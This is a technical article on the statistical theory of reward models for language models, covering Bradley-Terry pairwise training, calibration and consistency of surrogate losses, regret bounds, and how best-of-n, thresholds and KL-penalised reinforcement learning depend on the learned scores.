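# Surrogate loss consistency for reward models, from pairwise training to best-of-n, thresholds and reinforcement learning

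## How reward models are trained and what they are used for

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers of language models need such scores because there is no formula for much of what people want from an answer, such as tact or clarity. People can still pick the better of two answers, and a developer who collects enough of these choices can fit a score to them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure of that name, usually shortened to RLHF, as three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects preferences and trains a reward model on them, and finally adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

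Two OpenAI papers are usually cited for this procedure. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to general instructions and produced the InstructGPT models, the forerunners of ChatGPT.

Theorists treat the language model as a policy, meaning a distribution over answers for each prompt. The reference policy is the one that generates the answers to choose from, or the one that reinforcement learning starts from.

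### Preference pairs

Each record in a preference data set holds a prompt, the answer a judge chose and the one they rejected. Stiennon and colleagues showed paid labellers a post with two summaries and asked which was better; they released about 65,000 such comparisons. To collect more comparisons per session, Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers rank between four and nine answers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine answers yield 36 pairs, which are far from independent because each answer appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

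Language models now often judge the response pairs used to train reward models. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models, partly on 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had judged.

These labels are noisy. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The researchers in the summarisation project agreed with each other at about the same rate, so carelessness among contractors does not fully explain the noise. Any statistical model of the data has to allow for labellers sometimes preferring the worse answer.

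### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The standard choice is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each item has a strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of answer A is $e^{r_A}$, where $r_A$ is its reward, this becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

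The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) mentions a psychological interpretation of the formula, in which a judge perceives each reward with random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution and picks whichever answer looks better at that moment.

The model was originally used for tasks closer to ranking sports teams, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) contrast with reward modelling in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*. On a chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of two chatbots, 130 language models had each played more than 26,000 matches on average, which is enough to estimate each one's strength directly. In reward modelling, the items being compared are individual answers, and most appear in exactly one comparison. The answers that need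 scoring later are also ones that no judge has seen, so they wouldn't appear in a table of estimated strengths. The score therefore has to be a function of the text.

That function is usually a language model itself. The developer takes a trained model and adds a small layer that converts its internal representation of the whole answer into a single number. Training then adjusts the network so that the observed choices become as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. In practice this means minimising the average, over all pairs, of the negative log-likelihood

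$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_c) - \hat r(x, y_r)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model, $x$ the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on reward differences, which is a fair way to take the mystery out of it.

Take one pair. The reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 2 and the rejected answer a score of 0. The gap is 2, the predicted probability that the first answer wins is $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$, and the loss is $-\log 0.88 \approx 0.13$. Had the judge picked the other answer, the loss on the same scores would have been 2.13. Other gaps look like this:

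| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Predicted probability of the observed choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Once a pair has a large reward gap in the right direction, widening it barely lowers the loss, while a large gap in the wrong direction gives a loss roughly equal to the size of the gap. Noise in the labels keeps the gaps from growing forever. If three quarters of judges prefer A to B, the average loss on that pair is lowest at a gap of $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, where the predicted probability that A wins is exactly 0.75. A fitted gap therefore estimates the log odds that one answer wins.

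The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 100 give the same loss, 0.13, as scores of 2 and 0. The pairwise loss is therefore unaffected by a prompt offset, which is a number added to every score for one prompt.

### True reward, pairwise accuracy and regret

The true reward, the score that measures what is really wanted, is rarely available. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgment, so they hired labellers to apply that standard and trained a network to predict the labellers' judgments. Each step can introduce error. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". To measure the error, experimenters need a substitute for the true reward, typically a stronger model or an answer that a program can check.

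Reward models are usually graded on pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that they put in the right order. Random guessing scores 50%. The benchmark by Malik and colleagues is harder because it sets one correct answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the score from guessing to 25%. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between scores, so a right answer that wins by 0.01 counts as much as one that wins by 10. One section of the benchmark also considers these gaps, using questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between "red" and "green", which are both right.

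Regret is the shortfall against the best that was possible. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a learner that acts repeatedly, as the reward an optimal policy would have collected minus the reward the learner did collect. For reward models the same subtraction applies to several quantities, so the word needs a label each time:

- Surrogate regret is the excess of the training loss over its lowest possible value.
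- Misranking regret is the excess share of pairs in the wrong order.
- Selection regret is the true reward of the best answer among the samples minus that of the answer picked.
- Policy regret is the expected true reward of the best policy in the comparison minus that of the policy in hand.

Comparing a reward model with the best possible value matters because the labels are noisy. If judges split three to one on every pair, no reward model can match more than 75% of new labels on average. A model that matches 70% therefore has a misranking regret of five percentage points, even though it disagrees with 30% of the labels.

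### Picking the best of n

The simplest use of a reward model leaves the language model alone. In best-of-n, the developer samples $n$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,n\}} \hat r(x, y_i).$$

Malik and colleagues, for example, drew 16 answers per prompt for best-of-n sampling. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques. Rejection sampling, a closely related method, fine-tunes the language model on the top-scoring answers. Both methods compare only answers to the same prompt and keep only the best one, so its margin over the others and the order of the rest make no difference.

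### Accepting or rejecting one answer

A developer can use a fixed threshold $t$ to judge a single answer, accepting $y$ if its score $\hat r(x,y) \ge t$ and rejecting it otherwise. They might do this to filter training data, or to decide whether a chatbot should send an answer or try again.

Lambert's example of two ways to choose fine-tuning data also shows how a score cut-off differs from best-of-n. Five prompts have four scored answers each. Taking the top answer to each prompt, as best-of-n does, gives five answers with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five highest scores in the whole table amounts to a cut-off at 0.7, which admits two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored 0.6. Whether that is sensible depends on whether a 0.6 on the fifth prompt really marks a worse answer than a 0.7 on the third. Ordinary preference data cannot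 show this, because the judges only compared answers to the same prompt.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The third use changes the language model itself. A reinforcement learning algorithm samples answers from the current policy, has the reward model score them, and shifts probability towards the answers that scored well, over and over. Left unchecked, this invites overoptimisation, in which the reward-model score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

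$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers drawn from the new policy $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point.

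According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model saw in training. As the policy moves away from its starting point, the reward model has to score answers that the judges' data covers less and less well. Best-of-n has the same problem in a milder form. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty, partly because their reward functions had become less prone to overoptimisation. Those rewards mostly come from checking answers, though, so this reason does not carry over to learned reward models.

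The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy gives only two answers, each half the time, and their scores are again 2 and 0. With $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy gives the first answer 88% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it does so 98% of the time, and with $\beta = 4$ only 62%. Unlike in best-of-n, the size of the gap between the scores matters here. A reward model that scored the two answers 4 and 0 would have the same pairwise accuracy, but at $\beta = 1$ it would lead to the 98% policy.

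The same solution is the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises the same kind of pairwise loss without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for an answer's score gives $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that is equal for all answers to the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the developer can put the scaled log ratio into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on the preference pairs.

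### Where training and use part ways

Training lowers the average loss over the pairs that judges happened to see. Sun and colleagues argue that this matters less than it might seem, because later uses do not need accurate probabilities. They say a score is good enough if it puts answers in the same order as the true reward, however distorted its scale is.

Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model orders responses to the same prompt. A threshold can also work with a distorted scale if someone adjusts the cut-off to match, but only if the order is correct across prompts as well as within them, which ordinary preference pairs cannot establish. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every score preserves the order but has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the penalty coefficient $\beta$.

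Real reward models also get part of the order wrong, and the effect depends on which answers they misorder. Suppose a prompt has four candidate answers. One reward model swaps the two best and another swaps the two worst. Both order five of the six pairs correctly, but only the first picks the wrong answer in best-of-four. The second might still accept or reject the wrong answer when a threshold is used, if the threshold lies between the two worst answers. In reinforcement learning, the most harmful mistake may involve an answer that the trained policy learns to produce but that appears in no pair, because the reference policy almost never produces it.

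Each use depends on a different feature of the score. Best-of-n depends on which answer scores highest for a prompt, thresholding on the level of the score near the cut-off, and reinforcement learning on the size of the score gaps between answers that the new policy will come to favour. Pairwise training targets none of these directly. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy tracked best-of-n results closely and reinforcement learning results only roughly, which suggests that the mismatch is harmless for some uses and serious for others. The theoretical question is what a small pairwise loss guarantees about the regret of each use, and under which assumptions. The first property to check is consistency, which means that as the surrogate regret goes to zero, so does the regret of the intended use.

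## What it means for a pairwise loss to be consistent

To get high pairwise accuracy, developers minimise the logistic loss rather than the share of misordered pairs itself. That share changes only when two scores swap order, so a small adjustment to the network almost always leaves it unchanged, and gradient-based training can't tell which way to move. The logistic loss changes smoothly with every score. Statisticians worked out in the 2000s when such a substitution is safe for classification, where the task is to give an item one of two labels, but ranking turned out to be harder.

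### Target loss, surrogate loss and calibration

Let A and B be two answers to the same prompt $x$, and let $p$ be the probability that a judge prefers A. The reward model ranks A first if the gap $u = \hat r(x,A) - \hat r(x,B)$ is positive and B first if it is negative. The target loss is 1 if the judge's choice contradicts this ranking, 0 if it agrees, and 1/2 if $u = 0$. The surrogate loss is $\varphi(u)$ if the judge chooses A and $\varphi(-u)$ if the judge chooses B, for some function $\varphi$. For the logistic loss, $\varphi(u) = \log(1+e^{-u})$.

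The conditional risk is the expected loss on this one pair, averaged over what judges might choose. For the surrogate it is

$$C_\varphi(p,u) = p\,\varphi(u) + (1-p)\,\varphi(-u).$$

Suppose a fraction $p$ of judges prefer answer A to answer B. The expected target loss, the misranking error, is $1-p$ if the model ranks A first and $p$ if it ranks B first. The Bayes-optimal rule minimises this error on every pair, so it ranks first whichever answer more than half of judges prefer. The wrong order raises the error by $|2p-1|$, the misranking regret. For example, if 60% of judges prefer A, ranking B first raises the error from 40% to 60%, a regret of 0.2.

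A surrogate loss is consistent with a target loss if, for every data distribution, any sequence of models whose expected surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value also has expected target loss approaching its lowest possible value. The classical definition lets the model be any function, but a real network can represent only some functions.

Classification calibration is a condition on a single pair. For every $p \neq \tfrac12$, the best surrogate risk with a gap of the wrong sign (or zero) must be strictly higher than the best surrogate risk overall:

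$$\inf_{u\,:\,u(2p-1)\le 0} C_\varphi(p,u) \;>\; \inf_{u} C_\varphi(p,u).$$

*An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2022) gives an example that shows why the inequality must be strict. It pairs the hinge loss, $\varphi(u) = \max(0, 1-u)$, with an unusual decision rule that ranks A first only if the gap is at least 1. When a majority, but not everyone, prefers A, the hinge risk is lowest at a gap of exactly 1, where this rule ranks the pair correctly. At a gap of 0.999, the risk is almost the same but the rule ranks the pair incorrectly. A model could therefore get arbitrarily close to the minimum hinge risk and still rank the pair backwards. The hinge loss is calibrated for the usual rule, which looks only at the sign of the gap.

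Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that calibration is necessary and sufficient for consistency in binary classification. A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there, as Duchi, Mackey and Jordan restate in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (2012). Zhang had studied the same losses in 2004. Steinwart gave a more general treatment in 2007, based on how small the surrogate regret can be when the target regret is at least $\varepsilon$. If this lower limit is above zero for every positive $\varepsilon$, the target regret must vanish whenever the surrogate regret does.

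### What the minimiser shows about the judges

Four convex losses are common in this literature. All four are calibrated for classification, but they differ in the gap that minimizes the conditional risk.

| Loss | $\varphi(u)$ | Best gap | $p=0.55$ | $p=0.75$ | $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.94 |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | $\frac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.47 |
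| Squared | $(1-u)^2$ | $2p-1$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-u)$ | $1$ if $p>\frac12$, $-1$ if $p<\frac12$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the first three losses, anyone who knows the best gap can work backwards to $p$. The hinge loss discards that information. Between gaps of −1 and 1 its conditional risk is the straight line $1-(2p-1)u$, so the minimum sits at one end or the other whether the majority is 55% or 95%. (At exactly 50% every gap in that range is equally good.)

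*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2012) analyses consistency in terms of proper losses. A loss on probability forecasts is proper if forecasting the true probability minimises its expected value, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. The logistic, exponential and squared losses are strictly proper when a fixed increasing function converts the score into a forecast. For the logistic loss, that function is the sigmoid. The hinge loss has no such conversion but is still classification-calibrated, so classification calibration doesn't require accurate probabilities.

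The difference may not matter for best-of-n, but it does for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A reward model that minimised the hinge loss on each pair would put the same gap between two nearly equal answers as between a good answer and a terrible one.

### From surrogate regret to misranking regret

Consistency is a yes-or-no property and gives no numbers. A regret bound does, and for the logistic loss the derivation is short.

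Let $q = \sigma(u)$ be the reward model's predicted probability that A wins. The conditional risk is then $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$. It is lowest at $q = p$, where it equals the entropy of the judges' choice. Subtracting that minimum leaves

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The surrogate regret on one pair is the KL divergence from the judges' probability to the model's, measured in nats because the loss uses the natural logarithm.

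Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into a limit on the error in the probability:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \ge 2(p-q)^2.$$

Agarwal derives the same inequality from the curvature of the entropy function. Its second derivative, $-1/(p(1-p))$, is at most −4, so the regret is at least $\tfrac{4}{2}(p-q)^2$. She calls a loss $\lambda$-strongly proper if its regret is at least $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(p-q)^2$. The logistic and exponential losses have $\lambda = 4$, and the squared loss has $\lambda = 8$.

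Now suppose the model puts the pair in the wrong order. Then $p$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of one half, or $q$ is exactly one half, so the error $|p-q|$ is at least the distance from $p$ to one half. The misranking regret is twice that distance. Putting the pieces together,

$$|2p-1| = 2\left|p-\tfrac12\right| \le 2|p-q| \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

If the order is right, the misranking regret is zero and the bound holds trivially. It remains to average over pairs. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality), which gives

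$$\text{misranking regret} \le \sqrt{2 \times \text{surrogate regret}}.$$

Agarwal credits this bound to Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) proves a version with a factor of 2 instead of $\sqrt2$.

A surrogate regret of 0.02 nats therefore allows as much as 0.20 of excess misranking. Tightening the bound by a factor of 10 requires reducing surrogate regret by a factor of 100, so a bound of 0.02 requires a surrogate regret of 0.0002 nats.

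The bound is also close to tight. Suppose judges split 60:40 on every pair, and the reward model gives all answers almost the same score but always scores the less popular answer in a pair slightly higher. Its predicted probabilities are all about 0.5, so its surrogate regret is 0.0201 nats. But it ranks every pair in the wrong order, so its misranking regret is 0.20. A second model that predicts 0.7 for the more popular answer in each pair has a slightly higher surrogate regret, 0.023 nats, but no misranking regret.

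That example is close to the worst case because the judges are so closely divided. When judges mostly agree, ordering a pair wrongly adds much more surrogate regret, so fewer pairs can be wrong for the same total. The next table assumes that all pairs have the same split and that the total surrogate regret is 0.02 nats.

| Judges' split on every pair | Least surrogate regret from one wrong order (nats) | Misranking regret from one wrong order | Largest average misranking regret |
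|---|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 60:40 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 75:25 | 0.131 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 90:10 | 0.368 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 100:0 | 0.693 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In the last row the judges are unanimous, and the bound no longer has a square root. Gao and Zhou prove that in this case misranking regret is at most the surrogate regret divided by $\log 2$, which gives the same 0.03.

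When judges are noisy, the minimum possible loss is well above zero, so a developer who doesn't know how divided the judges are can't tell from a training curve how much of the loss is due to the reward model. If every pair splits 75:25, the minimum is 0.562 nats, and a reward model with a loss of 0.582 has a surrogate regret of 0.02.

For a single pair, the hinge loss has a better bound. Suppose $p > \tfrac12$. The lowest hinge risk is $2(1-p)$, and the lowest risk with a gap of zero or the wrong sign is 1. A wrong order therefore has hinge regret of at least $1 - 2(1-p) = 2p-1$, which is its misranking regret. So misranking regret is at most the hinge regret, with no square root. Reducing the hinge regret a hundredfold reduces the bound on misranking regret a hundredfold. Finocchiaro and colleagues show that every polyhedral loss (a convex loss made of finitely many flat pieces) has a linear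 bound like this, once a suitable rule converts its output into a decision.

A reward model's score gaps can't be set separately for each pair. This limits the evidence above, which might otherwise lead a developer to prefer the hinge loss for a model that only has to get the order right.

### Why ranking is harder than classification

A reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't set the gap for each pair independently, the way a classifier can make a separate prediction for every item. For answers A, B and C, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If the best gaps for the three pairs don't add up in this way, no set of scores can achieve all of them, and training has to produce a compromise. Calibration guarantees that the best gap for each pair has the right sign, but not that the gaps in the compromise do.

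One way around the difficulty is to drop the scores. In *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis treat ranking as classification of pairs and let the model be any function $f(x,x')$ of two items. The classification theory then applies in full, with a square-root bound for the logistic and exponential losses and a linear one for the hinge. But such a function may rank A above B, B above C and C above A. It corresponds to a judge who compares two answers at a time, whereas a reward model scores each answer separately.

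Gao and Zhou study actual scores and prove that calibration is necessary for consistency but no longer sufficient. Their main counterexample is the hinge loss. The following example fits the conditions in their proof. Three answers A, B and C have Bradley-Terry strengths of 2, 3 and 7, so B beats A 60% of the time, C beats B 70% of the time and C beats A 78% of the time. Judges compare each pair equally often. For each pair taken alone, the hinge loss is lowest when the stronger answer scores 1 higher than the weaker one. But if B scores 1 higher than A and C scores 1 higher than B, then C scores 2 higher than A.

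| Scores of A, B, C | Hinge loss, A–B | Hinge loss, B–C | Hinge loss, A–C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 2.07 |
| 0, ½, 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 2.14 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 2.04 |

The scores in the last row have the lowest hinge loss that any scores can achieve. They tie A with B, although 60% of judges prefer B. More data won't break the tie, and a tiny change in the scores would put A ahead of B while barely raising the hinge loss. The earlier linear bound still holds, but it is useless here because it measures regret from the pair-by-pair optimum, a total of 1.84. No scores can reach that total, so the regret on the right-hand side never gets near zero.

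The logistic loss has no such conflict on the same data. Its best gaps are $\log(3/2)$ between A and B, $\log(7/3)$ between B and C, and $\log(7/2)$ between A and C, and the first two add up to the third. The exponential loss halves all three gaps, so the first two still add up to the third.

Gao and Zhou's own setting is bipartite ranking, where each item is good with probability $\eta$ and bad otherwise, and the aim is to score good items above bad ones. The usual measure of success is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a random good item outscores a random bad one. They prove that a pairwise loss is consistent here if it is convex, differentiable everywhere and never increasing, with a negative slope at zero. The logistic and exponential losses meet these conditions. The hinge loss is inconsistent because of its corner at a gap of 1, but rounding off the corner, however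 slightly, restores consistency. The hinge loss also becomes consistent if each item is certain to be good or certain to be bad, because every gap of 1 or more then has zero loss and the three gaps no longer conflict.

The squared hinge loss, $\max(0,1-u)^2$, is also consistent. Gao and Zhou show that its best gaps for individual pairs don't add up either, so the scores have to compromise between pairs. This distorts the gaps but keeps the items in the right order. Additivity is therefore sufficient for consistency but not necessary. For reward models, though, additivity is safer to rely on than the general theorem, because the theorem's proof compares every item with the same population of rivals, and preference data rarely has that structure. The argument for the logistic and exponential losses doesn't need this condition, since scores that are optimal on every pair at once are optimal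 however often each pair appears.

Agarwal shows that in bipartite ranking a developer can do without pairs. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of items is good, and train the scores by fitting each item's own label with a $\lambda$-strongly proper loss. Then

$$\text{misranking regret} \le \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\pi(1-\pi)\sqrt{\lambda}}\,\sqrt{\text{surrogate regret}},$$

where both regrets are averages, the first over good-bad pairs and the second over single items. The proof has the same ingredients as before: a strongly proper loss limits the error in the estimated probability that an item is good, and accurate probabilities put items in the right order. This could apply to answers that a program has marked right or wrong. The constant is large, however. With half the answers right, a logistic regret of 0.02 nats per answer allows misranking regret of up to 0.40. With one answer in ten right, the bound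 comes out above 1 and so gives no guarantee.

### When one scale does not fit the preferences

The positive results depend on the pairs coming from good-or-bad labels. Without that structure, consistency is much harder to achieve. *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) considers preferences of any kind among a set of results, such as the pages a search engine returns for a query. The target loss adds up a penalty for each observed preference that the scores contradict.

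Their first result is that, unless P = NP, no convex loss is consistent for all preferences. Preferences can run in cycles, and finding the order with the smallest expected penalty requires breaking every cycle at the smallest total penalty, which is NP-hard. Convex losses are generally easy to minimise, so a consistent one would make this NP-hard problem easy to solve.

This difficulty extends beyond tangled preferences, as the 2010 paper's second result shows. The result assumes a low-noise condition that makes the right order obvious: whenever A leads B and B leads C, A's lead over C must be at least the sum of the other two leads. The paper proves that even then, no loss built by summing a convex function of the score gap over the observed preferences is consistent.

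The proportions in this example come from one of their proofs. Of every 100 comparisons, 25 are between A and B, and A wins them all. One is between B and C, and B wins it. The other 74 are between A and C, and A wins 50. A therefore leads B by 25 comparisons, B leads C by one, and A leads C by 26, so the low-noise condition holds and the right order is A, B, C.

Minimising the logistic loss on these proportions gives scores of about 0.79 for A, 0 for C and −2.47 for B. The model ranks C above B and predicts that B would beat C only 8% of the time, although B always does. B lost every comparison with A, while C won about a third of its comparisons with A. On a single scale, those results are strong evidence that B is worse than C, and they outweigh the direct comparisons between B and C. Although this would be a sensible inference from a small sample, these are the true proportions, so more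 comparisons would give the same scores.

The misranking regret in this example is only one percentage point, but that is enough to refute consistency, which requires the target regret to go to zero whenever the surrogate regret does.

Duchi and colleagues also propose a loss that is consistent under low noise. It is linear in the score gaps, with a penalty that stops the scores from growing without limit, and its minimiser orders the answers by wins minus losses. In the example, these differences are 51 for A, −24 for B and −27 for C, which gives the correct order. In their 2012 paper, they instead suggest combining many judgments about the same query before fitting scores. Neither remedy suits reward modelling very well, because most answers appear in only one comparison, which leaves no judgments to combine and few wins or losses to count.

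Calauzènes and others reached a similarly discouraging conclusion in 2012. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) cite this work and the 2010 paper to support the point that consistent ranking is difficult without strong assumptions about the data.

### What Bradley-Terry preferences repair

The Bradley-Terry model is one such assumption. If the judges' preferences follow it, the best gap for the logistic loss is the difference in true reward, $r_A - r_B$. These gaps are all differences of a single quantity, so they add up across pairs, and the true reward minimises the logistic loss on every pair at once.

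This also explains why the logistic loss succeeds in bipartite ranking. By a formula in Agarwal's paper, given that exactly one of two items is good, the probability that it is the first one is

$$\frac{\eta(1-\eta')}{\eta(1-\eta') + \eta'(1-\eta)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\eta'$ are the two items' probabilities of being good. Dividing top and bottom by $(1-\eta)(1-\eta')$ turns this into the Bradley-Terry formula, with each item's odds of being good as its strength. Good-or-bad labels produce Bradley-Terry preferences automatically.

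Under Bradley-Terry, the counterexample of Duchi and colleagues is impossible. If A nearly always beats B and B nearly always beats C, then A beats C even more reliably, so a 50 to 24 record between them could not occur. Majority preferences also cannot form cycles, and finding the best order is no longer NP-hard, because sorting by true reward is optimal. The right-hand side of the square-root bound can then reach zero for reward models, because some set of scores attains the optimum on every pair.

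Mohri and Zhong state that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model can represent the true reward, minimising the expected logistic loss leads to the true reward. Strictly, it leads to the true differences in reward between answers that judges compare, since adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. These differences are more than consistency for ranking requires or best-of-n can use. The Bradley-Terry assumption does not guarantee as much for other losses. Preferences among the answers with strengths 2, 3 and 7 follow the model exactly, but minimising the hinge loss still ties two of them.

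## What pairwise training leaves undetermined

Pairwise training does not fully determine the score, even when judges choose between answers exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the reward model can represent the true reward, and training reaches the lowest possible logistic loss on every pair. This is harmless for some uses of the score but not for others.

### One unknown number per prompt

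At the minimum, the model's predicted probability equals the judges' probability on every pair they compare. The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so equal probabilities mean equal gaps:

$$\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y') = r(x,y)-r(x,y').$$

Now fix one answer $y_0$ to the prompt, use it as $y'$, and rearrange:

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x), \qquad c(x) = \hat r(x,y_0)-r(x,y_0).$$

The extra term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it is a prompt offset. The pairwise loss does not depend on prompt offsets, so more data of the same kind cannot determine $c(x)$.

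For example, suppose two answers to one prompt have true rewards of 1 and 3, and two answers to another prompt have true rewards of 5 and 6. A reward model that scores the first pair 10 and 12 and the second pair 0 and 1 fits the preferences within each pair perfectly. But it scores both answers to the first prompt far above both answers to the second, even though their true rewards are lower.

The argument assumes that a chain of comparisons links any two answers to the prompt. If judges compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D, the prompt has two unknown numbers instead of one. Almost all real preference data looks like this, because most answers appear in only one comparison. The network's tendency to give similar texts similar scores links the separate pairs.

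*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether this ambiguity matters. The data are sufficient for an intended use if all reward functions that would produce the same data also always lead to the same result in that use.

The theorems cover agents that act over many steps, with comparisons between any two courses of action, including ones that start from different places. With Bradley-Terry noise, these comparisons determine the total reward of each course of action up to one constant shared by all starting points. For a language model, a prompt corresponds to a starting point. Because judges compare answers only within a prompt, each prompt has its own unknown constant.

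### Why the judges' mistakes are useful

The reward gaps between answers can be recovered only because judges are inconsistent. A judge who always picks the better of two answers reveals only their order. A pool of judges that picks the better answer 88% of the time reveals a gap of 2, and a pool that picks it 98% of the time reveals a gap of 4. Skalse and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, Bradley-Terry comparisons carry strictly more information about the reward than error-free ones. They warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

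The noise in judges' choices also sets the scale of the learned reward. Suppose judges prefer A to B with probability $\sigma(b(r_A - r_B))$, where a larger $b$ means more consistent judges. The standard loss assumes $b=1$, so if $b$ is really 2, perfect training gives $2r + c(x)$. The same preference data can come from a large reward difference judged inconsistently or a small one judged consistently. Training therefore recovers the true reward up to an offset only if that reward is measured in units of the judges' noise.

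Near-unanimous pairs cause problems too, not only fully unanimous ones. Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable neural network, trained on enough comparisons, approaches the true reward gaps. Their error bound contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is a preference probability. This factor is 4 for an even split and about 101 for a 99:1 split, so they advise comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

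### What other losses learn

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats reward modelling as binary classification and compares several convex losses on the score gap. For the logistic loss under Bradley-Terry, it restates the result above that the learned reward is the true reward plus a constant.

The squared loss learns something else. Scores usually can't achieve its best gap, $2p-1$, on every pair at once, so training finds a least-squares compromise. If both answers in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution $\mu$, setting the derivative for each answer's score to zero gives

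$$\hat r(y) = 2\,P\big(y \text{ beats a random answer from } \mu\big) + \text{constant}.$$

So the score is twice an average win rate, up to a constant. (Tang and colleagues leave out the factor of two.) The result does not require the Bradley-Terry model. Where that model holds, the win rate rises with the true reward, so the score ranks responses correctly.

The gaps between scores, however, depend on the rivals each answer is compared with, because win rates do. Suppose two answers have true rewards of 3 and 5. Against rivals with a reward of 0, they win 95% and 99% of the time, and the squared loss gives them scores 0.08 apart. With the same answers and judges but rivals with a reward of 4, they win 27% and 73% of the time, and the gap becomes 0.92.

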